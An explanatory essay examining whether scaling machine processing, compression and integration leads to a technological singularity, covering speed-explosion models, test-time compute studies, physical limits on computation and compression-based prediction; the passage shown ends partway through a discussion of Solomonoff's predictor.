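# Does a Technological Singularity Follow from Scaling Intelligence Beyond Human Levels?

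## What the claim says and what counts as a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so large in its effects, that human affairs cannot go on as before and nobody living earlier can predict what follows. In most accounts, the cause is machine intelligence. Some proponents argue that intelligence consists of processing, compressing and integrating information, and that machines can outdo the human brain at each of these. They claim that engineers can keep improving all three, and that a singularity follows more or less automatically if they are scaled far enough.

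Stated that way, the claim is a reconstruction from parts that appear separately in many writers' work, and it would be unfair to attribute the whole to any one of them. Two texts come fairly close. The blog post *How to Compress AI Timelines* equates intelligence with a single component, compression ("Intelligence is compression. Not something like compression"), and concludes that people can schedule the Singularity. *Rise of artificial general intelligence* (2023) argues that by the time machines match human intellect, they will also have faster processing, more memory and quick access to everything on the web, and will therefore go on improving exponentially or faster. Those advantages would make a machine better, but it takes a further argument to show that its successors will arrive at an ever quicker pace.

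### Processing, compression and integration

Processing means carrying out computational steps. A shopkeeper does it when adding up a bill by hand, and a chip does it when doing the multiplications behind the next word of a chatbot's reply. Processing can be measured by speed (steps per second) or by the total number of steps. A slow computer that runs for a month may carry out more steps than a fast one that runs for an hour.

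Compression means describing data in fewer bits by finding its regularities. *Information compression, intelligence, computing, and mathematics* (Wolff, 2015) gives the example of a sports coach who writes "push-ups (×10)" instead of writing "push-up" ten times. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, is a machine example, because predicting well and compressing well are mathematically the same thing. Better predictions make the record of a text shorter. Recording a symbol takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability was one eighth.

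Integration means using information held by separate parts, processors or agents together on one problem. Doctors do this at a case conference, where one has the scan, another has the blood results and a third has known the patient for years. Computers do it when thousands of chips each process a different part of a model's training data and pool their results to update the model.

Theories of intelligence give these components very different weights. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman puts processing and integration at the centre. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) argues that any intelligent system is limited by how much sensory information it can process, integrate and compare with memory in a minimum of time. He also explains why adding processing units makes integration harder. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other, U units need U(U − 1) lines, so ten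 units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting sparsely, with each module of the human cortex linked to roughly a thousand others. Even so, long-range wiring rises from 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets to about 35% in humans, and signals take longer to cross the greater distances. Hofman estimates that processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size. Beyond that, extra neurons would hinder integration more than they added to processing. The figure is an extrapolation from living primates and assumes the same design throughout, so it does not carry over to computers, but it does show that scaling one component can come at the expense of another.

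Wolff argues that much of perception, thought, computing and mathematics is compression, which works by finding patterns that match and merging them. For example, a person's two eyes receive nearly identical images, but the person sees one scene. Similarly, someone who has repeatedly seen black clouds with rain can merge those experiences into a single pattern and use it to predict rain.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg gives a broader list in *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024). He likens intelligence to a calculus that differentiates, correlates and integrates information, and he ties all of this to goals. He divides the work into "solving", which resolves immediate uncertainty, and "planning", which breaks a complex goal into subgoals and weighs the routes through them. The narrower three-component list includes neither goals nor planning, so on his account a system could excel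 at all three components and still lack part of intelligence.

Others object to equating intelligence with any one component. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds "obvious weaknesses" in identifying intelligence with processing power. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) similarly objects that compression needs prior structures to work with and does not explain where a new structure, such as Newton's concept of force, comes from. A defender of compression could reply that a new concept is what lets a physicist describe more observations in fewer words. That seems a fair answer, but it does not explain how anyone finds the concept. The three components look more useful as a list of things engineers can measure and scale than as a definition of intelligence.

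### The senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for him the creation of minds greater than human ones was essential. He wrote that he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030.

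Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the word "singularity" in 2005. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes his definition of it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil explicitly denies that anything becomes infinite. He expects computation and memory to reach vast levels, but he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see. This is the singularity in the broad sense, a break in human affairs or in people's ability to foresee them.

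An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea than a singularity. It is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI systems improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good raised this possibility in 1965. The term describes a mechanism, whereas "singularity", as von Neumann and Vinge used it, describes an outcome. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) nonetheless use the two terms interchangeably, for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Recent work focuses on the mechanism. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven explosion as a self-improvement loop strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. Whether this definition is met could be checked. People within the AI industry now write about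 the idea too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors at two of the leading AI developers, Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI and Jack Clark at Anthropic.

The strict sense comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point if its value grows past every limit as its input approaches that point. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the word this way for a scenario in which self-accelerating advances produce infinite progress in finite time. No physical quantity will become infinite, so a strict singularity is a property of a model, and the model must stop being accurate before the date at which it reaches infinity.

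It matters which sense of "singularity" a speaker means. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. That is at least arguable in the broad sense, but it is a contradiction in the strict sense because an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 volume of essays for and against the idea of a singularity, reports in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence here means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Eden's finding is an editor's reading of the literature rather than a survey of it, and the word "careful" excludes some accounts. The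 accounts also agree less than the list suggests, because they differ on what accelerates. For Good it is intelligence, for Kurzweil the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson the growth rate of the economy. The list is still useful because someone can accept some of its items and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics Eden discusses, accepts superintelligence and acceleration but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need be no more important than earlier jumps in complexity.

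### Level, rate and doubling times

Superintelligence is a level of capability, and reaching it does not by itself mean that capability will grow faster and faster. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, but none has ever designed a better calculator. The same could be true of a far more general machine. Vinge wrote that if nobody managed to automate the design work behind each new generation of hardware, performance would level off, leaving people with some very powerful computers that they could not improve further.

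"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth. In exponential growth, the quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The simplest case is x = C/(T − t), where t is the present date, T is a fixed future date and C is a constant. Each doubling of x then takes half the time remaining until T. The table compares three kinds of growth whose first doubling takes ten years.

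| Doubling | Same amount added each year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Third | 40 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Fourth | 80 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| Fifth | 160 years | 10 years | 0.625 years |
| All five | 310 years | 50 years | 19.4 years |

In the hyperbolic column, the total time never passes 20 years, however many doublings there are. The first ten take 19.98 years, and at year 20 the formula gives infinity. But shrinking doubling times do not always produce a singularity. If successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, each is shorter than the last, yet their sum grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite at a finite date. A strict singularity requires doubling times that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

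The best-known attempt to fit such a curve to real data used world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues took 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and found that growth had repeatedly exceeded expectations. Doubling times had been shrinking for centuries. If they kept shrinking, as Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Through the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than many demographers' projections. Around 1993 the real population began to fall behind the curve as birth rates declined, because the equation did not account for parents choosing to have fewer children. Enikos' *Το 1960 επιστήμονες προέβλεψαν ότι το τέλος του κόσμου θα ερχόταν* reports that Ilya Nikitin, an independent researcher, told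 The Debrief that the equation gives about 96 billion people for 2025, compared with an actual 8.2 billion. A hyperbolic trend can evidently hold for a very long time and then stop for a reason that was hard to foresee from the earlier data.

### The claim as five steps

With these distinctions in hand, the claim becomes a chain of inferences:

1. Machines can exceed human levels of processing, compression and integration.
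2. Together, these components yield superhuman ability.
3. People, or the machines themselves, apply that ability to improving the components.
4. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
5. The process lasts long enough to transform the world.

Scaling the components is the first step. Digital components already have an enormous advantage in raw speed, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, puts at ten million times. The case is less simple for compression and integration, partly because it is harder to say what the human level is.

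Scaling may also supply the second step, but the theories of intelligence disagree about this. If Wolff is right, a far better compressor should be a far better thinker, whereas if Hochberg is right, somebody still has to add goals and planning. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) sets out conditions for an "intelligence singularity" but doubts that there is enough room above the human level for exponential improvement, or at least for more than a few degrees of it. This is one author's doubt rather than a demonstration, and even if it is correct, a machine would still keep its lead in speed.

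Scaling does not establish any of the remaining three steps. The third concerns what people do with their machines, and it is the least speculative, since AI companies already report that using AI speeds up their own research. The fourth is about a rate, which no level of ability settles. A more capable researcher finds improvements faster, but the remaining improvements may also be harder to find, and the pace depends on which effect is larger. The fourth step is also ambiguous. Exponential growth satisfies it if an improvement means a fixed amount of progress, because each equal increment arrives sooner than the one before, but if an improvement means a doubling, growth must be faster than exponential. The fifth step is about how long the process runs before it meets a ceiling, and von Foerster's curve shows why we shouldn't assume the answer.

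The claim needs more or less of the chain depending on which kind of singularity is meant. An intelligence explosion needs the first four steps. A singularity in the strict sense needs the stronger reading of the fourth step, with doubling times that shrink fast enough. A break in human affairs may need less. Machines that reached a superhuman level and then improved at a steady pace, or hardly at all, could still change the world beyond recognition if people put enough of them to work. Someone who expects that outcome can call it a singularity in von Neumann's sense, but they have not shown that anything accelerates.

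## Faster processing and the speed explosion

Chips have doubled in speed many times, while the engineers who design them still think at the same pace. If the designers were programs running on those chips, each faster generation would speed up the work on the next one. This is the idea of a speed explosion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the subject, traces it to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher known for a mathematical theory of inductive inference, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI.

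### Two years, one year, six months

Solomonoff's version is mostly about the number of researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that engineers could build machines as able as human computer scientists, and that the price of computing halved every four years. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He then wrote two equations:

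dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, money adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows, and setting A to 0.173 reproduces the four-year halving in cost for a community of the original size. Together they give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2, where c is the size of the community. Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so a community twice the size grows about four times as fast. This growth is hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R.

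Solomonoff calculated that infinity is about 4.6 years away if one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy a machine community as large as the human one (R = 1). With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21.5. He did not take the infinity literally, writing that such infinities usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price falls had depended on a series of radically new technologies. He did think the community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

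Yudkowsky's 1996 version is about speed itself. Computing speed doubles every two years with humans doing the design work. Once AIs do that work, he argued, speed doubles every two subjective years, where a subjective year is the amount of thinking a human designer does in a year. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

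Only speed increases in this argument. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he notes that they would work well together. If every two subjective years produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four objective years.

Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the step from two years to two subjective years needs its own argument. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, conceded much of this. He called the passage an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified an endless run of doublings at a constant interval. He still thought the illustration made the point that people can't extrapolate from the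 human pace of progress once AIs can change that pace.

Hanson's second objection can be put in numbers. In the series, every doubling is assumed to take the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes k times as much subjective work as the one before, it takes k/2 times as much calendar time, because the designers are twice as fast each time.

| Doubling | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
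|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 1.13 years | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| Fourth | 0.25 years | 0.84 years | 2 years | 6.75 years |
| Fifth | 0.13 years | 0.63 years | 2 years | 10.1 years |
| Total without end | 4 years | 8 years | no limit | no limit |

For k below 2, the total is 4/(2 − k) years, which comes to 40 years at k = 1.9. At k = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and the AI designers produce the same steady exponential growth that human engineers did before them. Above 2, progress slows down even though the designers keep getting faster. A speed explosion in the strict sense therefore requires k to be below 2, and k is implicitly 1 in the original argument. The research effort behind faster chips has grown over the decades, which suggests that k is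 above 1 but doesn't settle whether it is above 2.

The question is hard to settle from history, because human designers don't get faster when their chips do. Yudkowsky's later post *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers working only with computers from 1998, and then with sealed boxes containing computers from 2018. He can't say how much either change would affect the next generation of chips, but he doubts that the old machines would slow progress all the way to its 1998 rate. Better computers speed up only the part of the engineers' work that computers do, whereas in Yudkowsky's speed explosion scenario they speed up all of it.

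That is a second assumption, and it may be the less plausible of the two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, includes real time among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. An experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run at its own pace, and building things takes time however quickly someone designs them. Suppose that each new chip needs six months in a factory, and keep k at 1. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on. Because they never take less than six months, their sum has no limit, so a small fixed delay is enough to prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. After the first few years, growth settles towards an exponential with a doubling time of half a year, which would still be about a thousandfold every five years.

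### The view from inside and from outside

Marcus Hutter argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even if a speed explosion took place, programs living in a simulated world might not notice it. If the extra computing power sped up the programs and their surroundings equally, every clock they could consult would speed up too. They could detect the change only by looking out at the physical world, which would seem to slow down.

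At a millionfold acceleration, if a human took ten seconds to answer a question, the insiders would experience a wait of almost four months. A laboratory experiment that lasts a day would take more than 2,700 years for them. If the acceleration is hyperbolic, the insiders would experience endless time within a finite period of physical time, and the outside world would appear to them to come to a halt. Hutter remarks that humans would look slower to the insiders, but not dumber.

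People outside would see the reverse. For a while they could record what happened and study it in slow motion, falling further behind. Later their recorders would fail to keep up, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter adds that a society with good reason to save memory will compress its records, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. The outsiders might then see only noise while the insiders noticed nothing unusual, and he wonders whether an intelligence explosion would have happened at all in that case.

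This conclusion applies most naturally to what he calls an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers, so outsiders would compete for resources with much faster opponents and would probably have to flee. They would certainly notice that, whether or not they recognized it as intelligence. A speed explosion could therefore end human affairs as people know them without anyone, inside or outside, noticing that minds were getting better.

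An agent that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think between events, so Hutter expects it to make better decisions, although it also receives less information per hour of thinking. He suspects that there is a limit to what thought can extract from limited information. He also asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives all the same answers more slowly.

### The fast-thinking dog

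In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that a singularity does not follow from faster processing. He adapts an example from Vinge, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he sees no guarantee that a higher clock speed can replace them. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he denies that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. Hutter, who is far more sympathetic to the singularity, also says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

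Vinge also made a comparison in which enough speed does amount to a difference in kind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of his 1993 essay, he compares human thought with natural selection. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than evolution does, while humans run through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines running such simulations at much higher speeds to bring an equally radical break. But humans gained their advantage from a different method, testing ideas mentally so that nobody has to die from the bad ones, rather than from faster natural selection.

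The benefit of faster processing depends on the method being sped up. A dog has no method that leads to chess, so more time would not help it. At the other extreme, exhaustive search can solve any problem with a finite list of candidate answers, given enough time. A program could in theory play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, but no computer that people could build would finish the search. Extra speed helps little here. If a search needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, doubling the speed raises the manageable size by one, and a millionfold speedup raises it from 100 to about 120.

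Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy examples, and that breakthroughs have come from better ways of narrowing the search. Walsh makes a related argument about problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computer's speed, though he acknowledges that these results often concern the worst case, while AI systems use rules of thumb. An advocate of speed therefore needs a method that benefits from extra time but is guided well enough not to waste it.

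### More computation per question

Reasoning models are such a method. Developers train these language models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and each token requires another pass through the network. Letting the model write for longer is therefore similar to giving it faster hardware, because in both cases the same system can take more steps before the deadline.

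*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) compares models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on logic problems of increasing size. When the general-purpose model V3 had to answer immediately, its accuracy soon fell to chance or to zero. When it could write out its working, it stayed accurate on much larger problems, and lost accuracy mainly on XOR and its negation, functions whose answer flips whenever any one input flips. The network was the same in both conditions, so the extra steps alone let V3 solve problems that it otherwise failed. The reasoning model R1 stayed nearly perfect throughout, but its training also differed, so its advantage over V3 can't be attributed to extra steps alone.

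A model can use more computation on a question by producing a longer chain of thought, sampling many complete answers and choosing among them, or searching over partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between these methods. They fail in different ways, so a single figure for the computation used on a question can mislead.

In repeated sampling, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching 99% takes 44 attempts when p is 10% and 459 when p is 1%. If p is zero, as it is for the dog, no number of attempts is enough. Even a successful attempt is useful only if someone, or some program, can tell it apart from the failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern qualitatively. Weak models mostly repeat their failures, middling ones have the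 most to gain, and strong ones soon run out of questions they still get wrong.

When extra computation helps, each further gain usually requires multiplying it. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots the accuracy of 19 models against the logarithm of the computation they used per question. The plot is close to a straight line that eventually flattens, so each tenfold increase in computation adds a similar number of percentage points until the gains run out. The gains run out below 10¹⁶ operations per question on easier mathematics tests, and at much higher levels on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Some problems remain unsolved however much computation a model uses. Each point represents a different model, however, so part of the slope may come from better models rather than longer thinking.

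In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tracked how a given type of model performed as its compute budget rose. Across eight open models and more than 30 billion generated tokens, performance with the best strategy at each budget kept rising with the budget, although no single strategy was best everywhere. Longer reasoning alone does not guarantee this improvement, since several studies have found that accuracy falls once a chain of thought passes its ideal length.

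Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, looked at how performance declines as problems grow. They gave five versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tasks such as adding up a list of n whole numbers between 0 and 100. The probability of a correct answer fell roughly as

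p(n) = floor + (start − floor)·e^(−n/ν)

where ν is the list length at which the part above the floor has shrunk to 37%. It was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. This is the curve one would expect if each added number brought a fixed chance of a slip, about one in 26 for the smallest model and one in 364 for the largest. A faster chip doesn't change that chance. It helps only if the model spends the time it has gained on checking its work or trying again.

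Making the model larger helped, but with diminishing returns. On the addition task, doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. There was little sign that larger models needed fewer tokens for a correct answer. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the best current systems would do much better on these tasks, so the shape of the decline is more likely to generalize than the numbers.

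A developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the extra computation used to answer each question. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. If each tenfold increase in computation produces the same gain in accuracy, a constant budget would then buy one such gain about every 20 months, so accuracy would rise at a steady rate while computation grew exponentially.

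Chess has a longer record of this kind. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows the ratings of chess programs rising in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. The post treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and every further 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh argues more generally that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. But the doubling times of chess programs do not get shorter on either scale.

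The dog objection is therefore correct about dogs but misleading about systems that can already make some progress on a problem. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems using a lot of computation have produced a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Better training presumably contributed too, so these results don't isolate the effect of speed. But they make it hard to maintain that more processing power only produces the same thoughts sooner.

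### Physical ceilings

The argument so far has assumed that enough work will always produce another doubling, but physics limits how many are possible. One constraint is the speed of light. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so in a chip that runs at three billion cycles per second, no signal can travel more than 10 centimetres per cycle. A faster clock requires either a smaller machine or parts that wait for each other less often.

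Energy is another constraint. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases heat equal to at least the temperature times the Boltzmann constant times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put the human brain's consumption at 12 watts. At Landauer's limit, a machine using 12 watts could erase about 4 × 10²¹ bits per second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain can perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the machine could perform at least 400 times as many operations per second as the brain on the same power. A computer that never erased anything could in principle escape this limit, though Stiefel and Coggan think that unlikely at the speeds required.

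The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a much higher limit on processing speed in *Nature* in 2000. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all of its mass became energy. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* describes this design as particularly impractical because running it once would turn the whole machine into energy.

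Lloyd's machine also shows that a computer can have enormous total processing power without being equally fast at sequential work. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2012), a summary of his article, each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second. Light would need about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and in that time a bit could flip some three billion times. The parts would therefore have to work almost independently, performing far more operations in parallel than in sequence. A speed explosion needs designers that think faster, and some design work cannot be split among processors. In closing lines quoted by Clark (2000), Lloyd put the machine's performance about 40 orders of magnitude above that of the computers of the day. Chips would close that gap in 250 years at their historical pace, but he called such an extrapolation highly unlikely.

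Stiefel and Coggan argue that energy will stop engineers much earlier. They estimate the power a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers: the brain's 12 watts, the factor by which brains are more efficient than computers, the number of brains the machine must match, and the factor by which it must surpass them. They set the efficiency factor at 2.7 × 10¹³ and the last factor at 3, based on the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees. Surpassing a single brain by this much would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, and surpassing all eight billion would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts.

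The estimates depend almost entirely on the efficiency factor, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its simulation of ten million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took over eight hours to simulate one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and then corrected for the simulation's slowness. They give the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸, but it is about 2.3 × 10⁸. Correcting this error lowers their estimates by a factor of four, which would not change the conclusion.

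A more serious problem is using the energy needed to simulate a brain to estimate what an equally intelligent machine would need. Simulating a system can take far more energy than doing the same task directly, as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more energy than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and reply that any machine as intelligent as a brain must carry out the same amount of computation in some form, and that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. But this assumes that most of what goes on inside a neuron is computation the machine would have to reproduce, which is the point in dispute.

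Their paper includes the figures needed for a rival estimate. The supercomputer Frontier performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second that Hutter cites for a brain would take between 12 and 125 kilowatts, which is expensive but ordinary. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand brains at ten times human speed would need between 1.2 and 12.5 gigawatts, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of US capacity. Matching all of humanity three times over would still require at least 250 times what the country can generate. Counting the brain's operations in this way is contentious, and Stiefel and Coggan doubt that the comparison with computers means much. Still, the two estimates for the same brain differ by a factor of hundreds of millions or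 more, so energy estimates can't yet settle whether a superintelligence is possible.

### How much room the ceilings leave

Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics rules out infinite speed. Chalmers argues that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so machines could far exceed it in a relatively short time. Hutter imagines people or machines converting the whole planet into computronium, the best possible computer for a given amount of matter. He says this would create a vastly different world and counts it as a reasonable approximation to a true singularity, but thinks engineering difficulties may stop the process well before that point.

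This reply preserves the broad sense of "singularity" but not the strict one. A civilization whose machines thought a million times faster than people would be a break with human affairs as we know them, even if the machines never got any faster. The reply also can't establish an explosion, because we can't infer how quickly machines will speed up from how much faster than the brain they could become. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches a singularity, and they say that nobody knows where the bend would begin for AI research.

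How long the designers would need to reach a speed ceiling is still open, because it depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last. Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic, that the ceiling is a million times the starting speed, or about twenty doublings. If each doubling takes 1.5 times the work of the last, the designers reach the ceiling after 7.97 years. Without a ceiling, the model reaches infinite speed at 8 years, so the limit barely changes the date. If each doubling takes twice the work of the last, they need 40 years, and if it takes three times the work, they need about 13,300. The fixed six months in the factory for each doubling matter most in the fastest of these cases, where they turn eight years into eighteen.

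## Better compression and the limits of prediction

Just as physics limits how fast a machine can run, the text itself limits how well a model can predict it, because part of any text is random or depends on facts that nobody could infer from the earlier words. Developers train a language model by reducing its prediction errors towards that limit, and the error measure they track is also a measure of compression. We therefore know more about how scaling affects compression than about how it affects the other components.

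### How a prediction shortens a message

Suppose a weather station records S for a sunny day and R for a rainy one, and eight days produce the record SSSSRRRR. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol that the predictor gave probability p. If the predictor gives every symbol a probability of one half, the record takes eight bits. A better predictor gives a higher probability to the previous day's symbol. The table compares three values for that probability, all with even odds on the first day.

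| Probability of a repeat | First day | Six repeats | One change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 6 bits | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| 7/8 | 1 bit | 1.16 bits | 3 bits | 5.16 bits |
| 127/128 | 1 bit | 0.07 bits | 7 bits | 8.07 bits |

The moderately confident predictor needs almost three fewer bits than the coin toss. The overconfident one needs slightly more than the coin toss, because a single wrong prediction adds seven bits. Expecting a pattern only helps if the pattern exists. If sun and rain had alternated, the moderately confident predictor would have needed 22 bits.

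In arithmetic coding, a symbol can take up a fraction of a bit because the encoder turns the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides this interval in proportion to the probabilities of the possible first symbols, keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, and divides that part in the same way for the next one. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with the word AIXI. Its toy model assigns A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. The model then assigns I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After four letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify the interval, compared with 32 digits in ordinary text storage. Likely symbols leave a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify. A receiver with the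 same model can repeat the divisions and recover the word.

A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding a letter to a text makes the compressed file two bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of one quarter. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, a common file-compression program, complete photographs from the left half of each row of pixels. The results were incoherent and much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022.

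Language models are trained to minimize this quantity. Their loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, measured in bits with a base-2 logarithm and in nats with a natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### The ideal predictor

The shortest possible description of a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. In symbols,

K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) such that U(p) = x

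where U is a computer that can run any program, p is a program that makes it print the string x and stop, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The first million digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one. There are too few short programs to go round, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Switching to a different programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string.

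Ray Solomonoff, who also wrote the equations for a growing community of artificial researchers, turned short descriptions into a method of prediction. His predictor averages the forecasts of every program that makes forecasts, and gives more weight to the shorter ones:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

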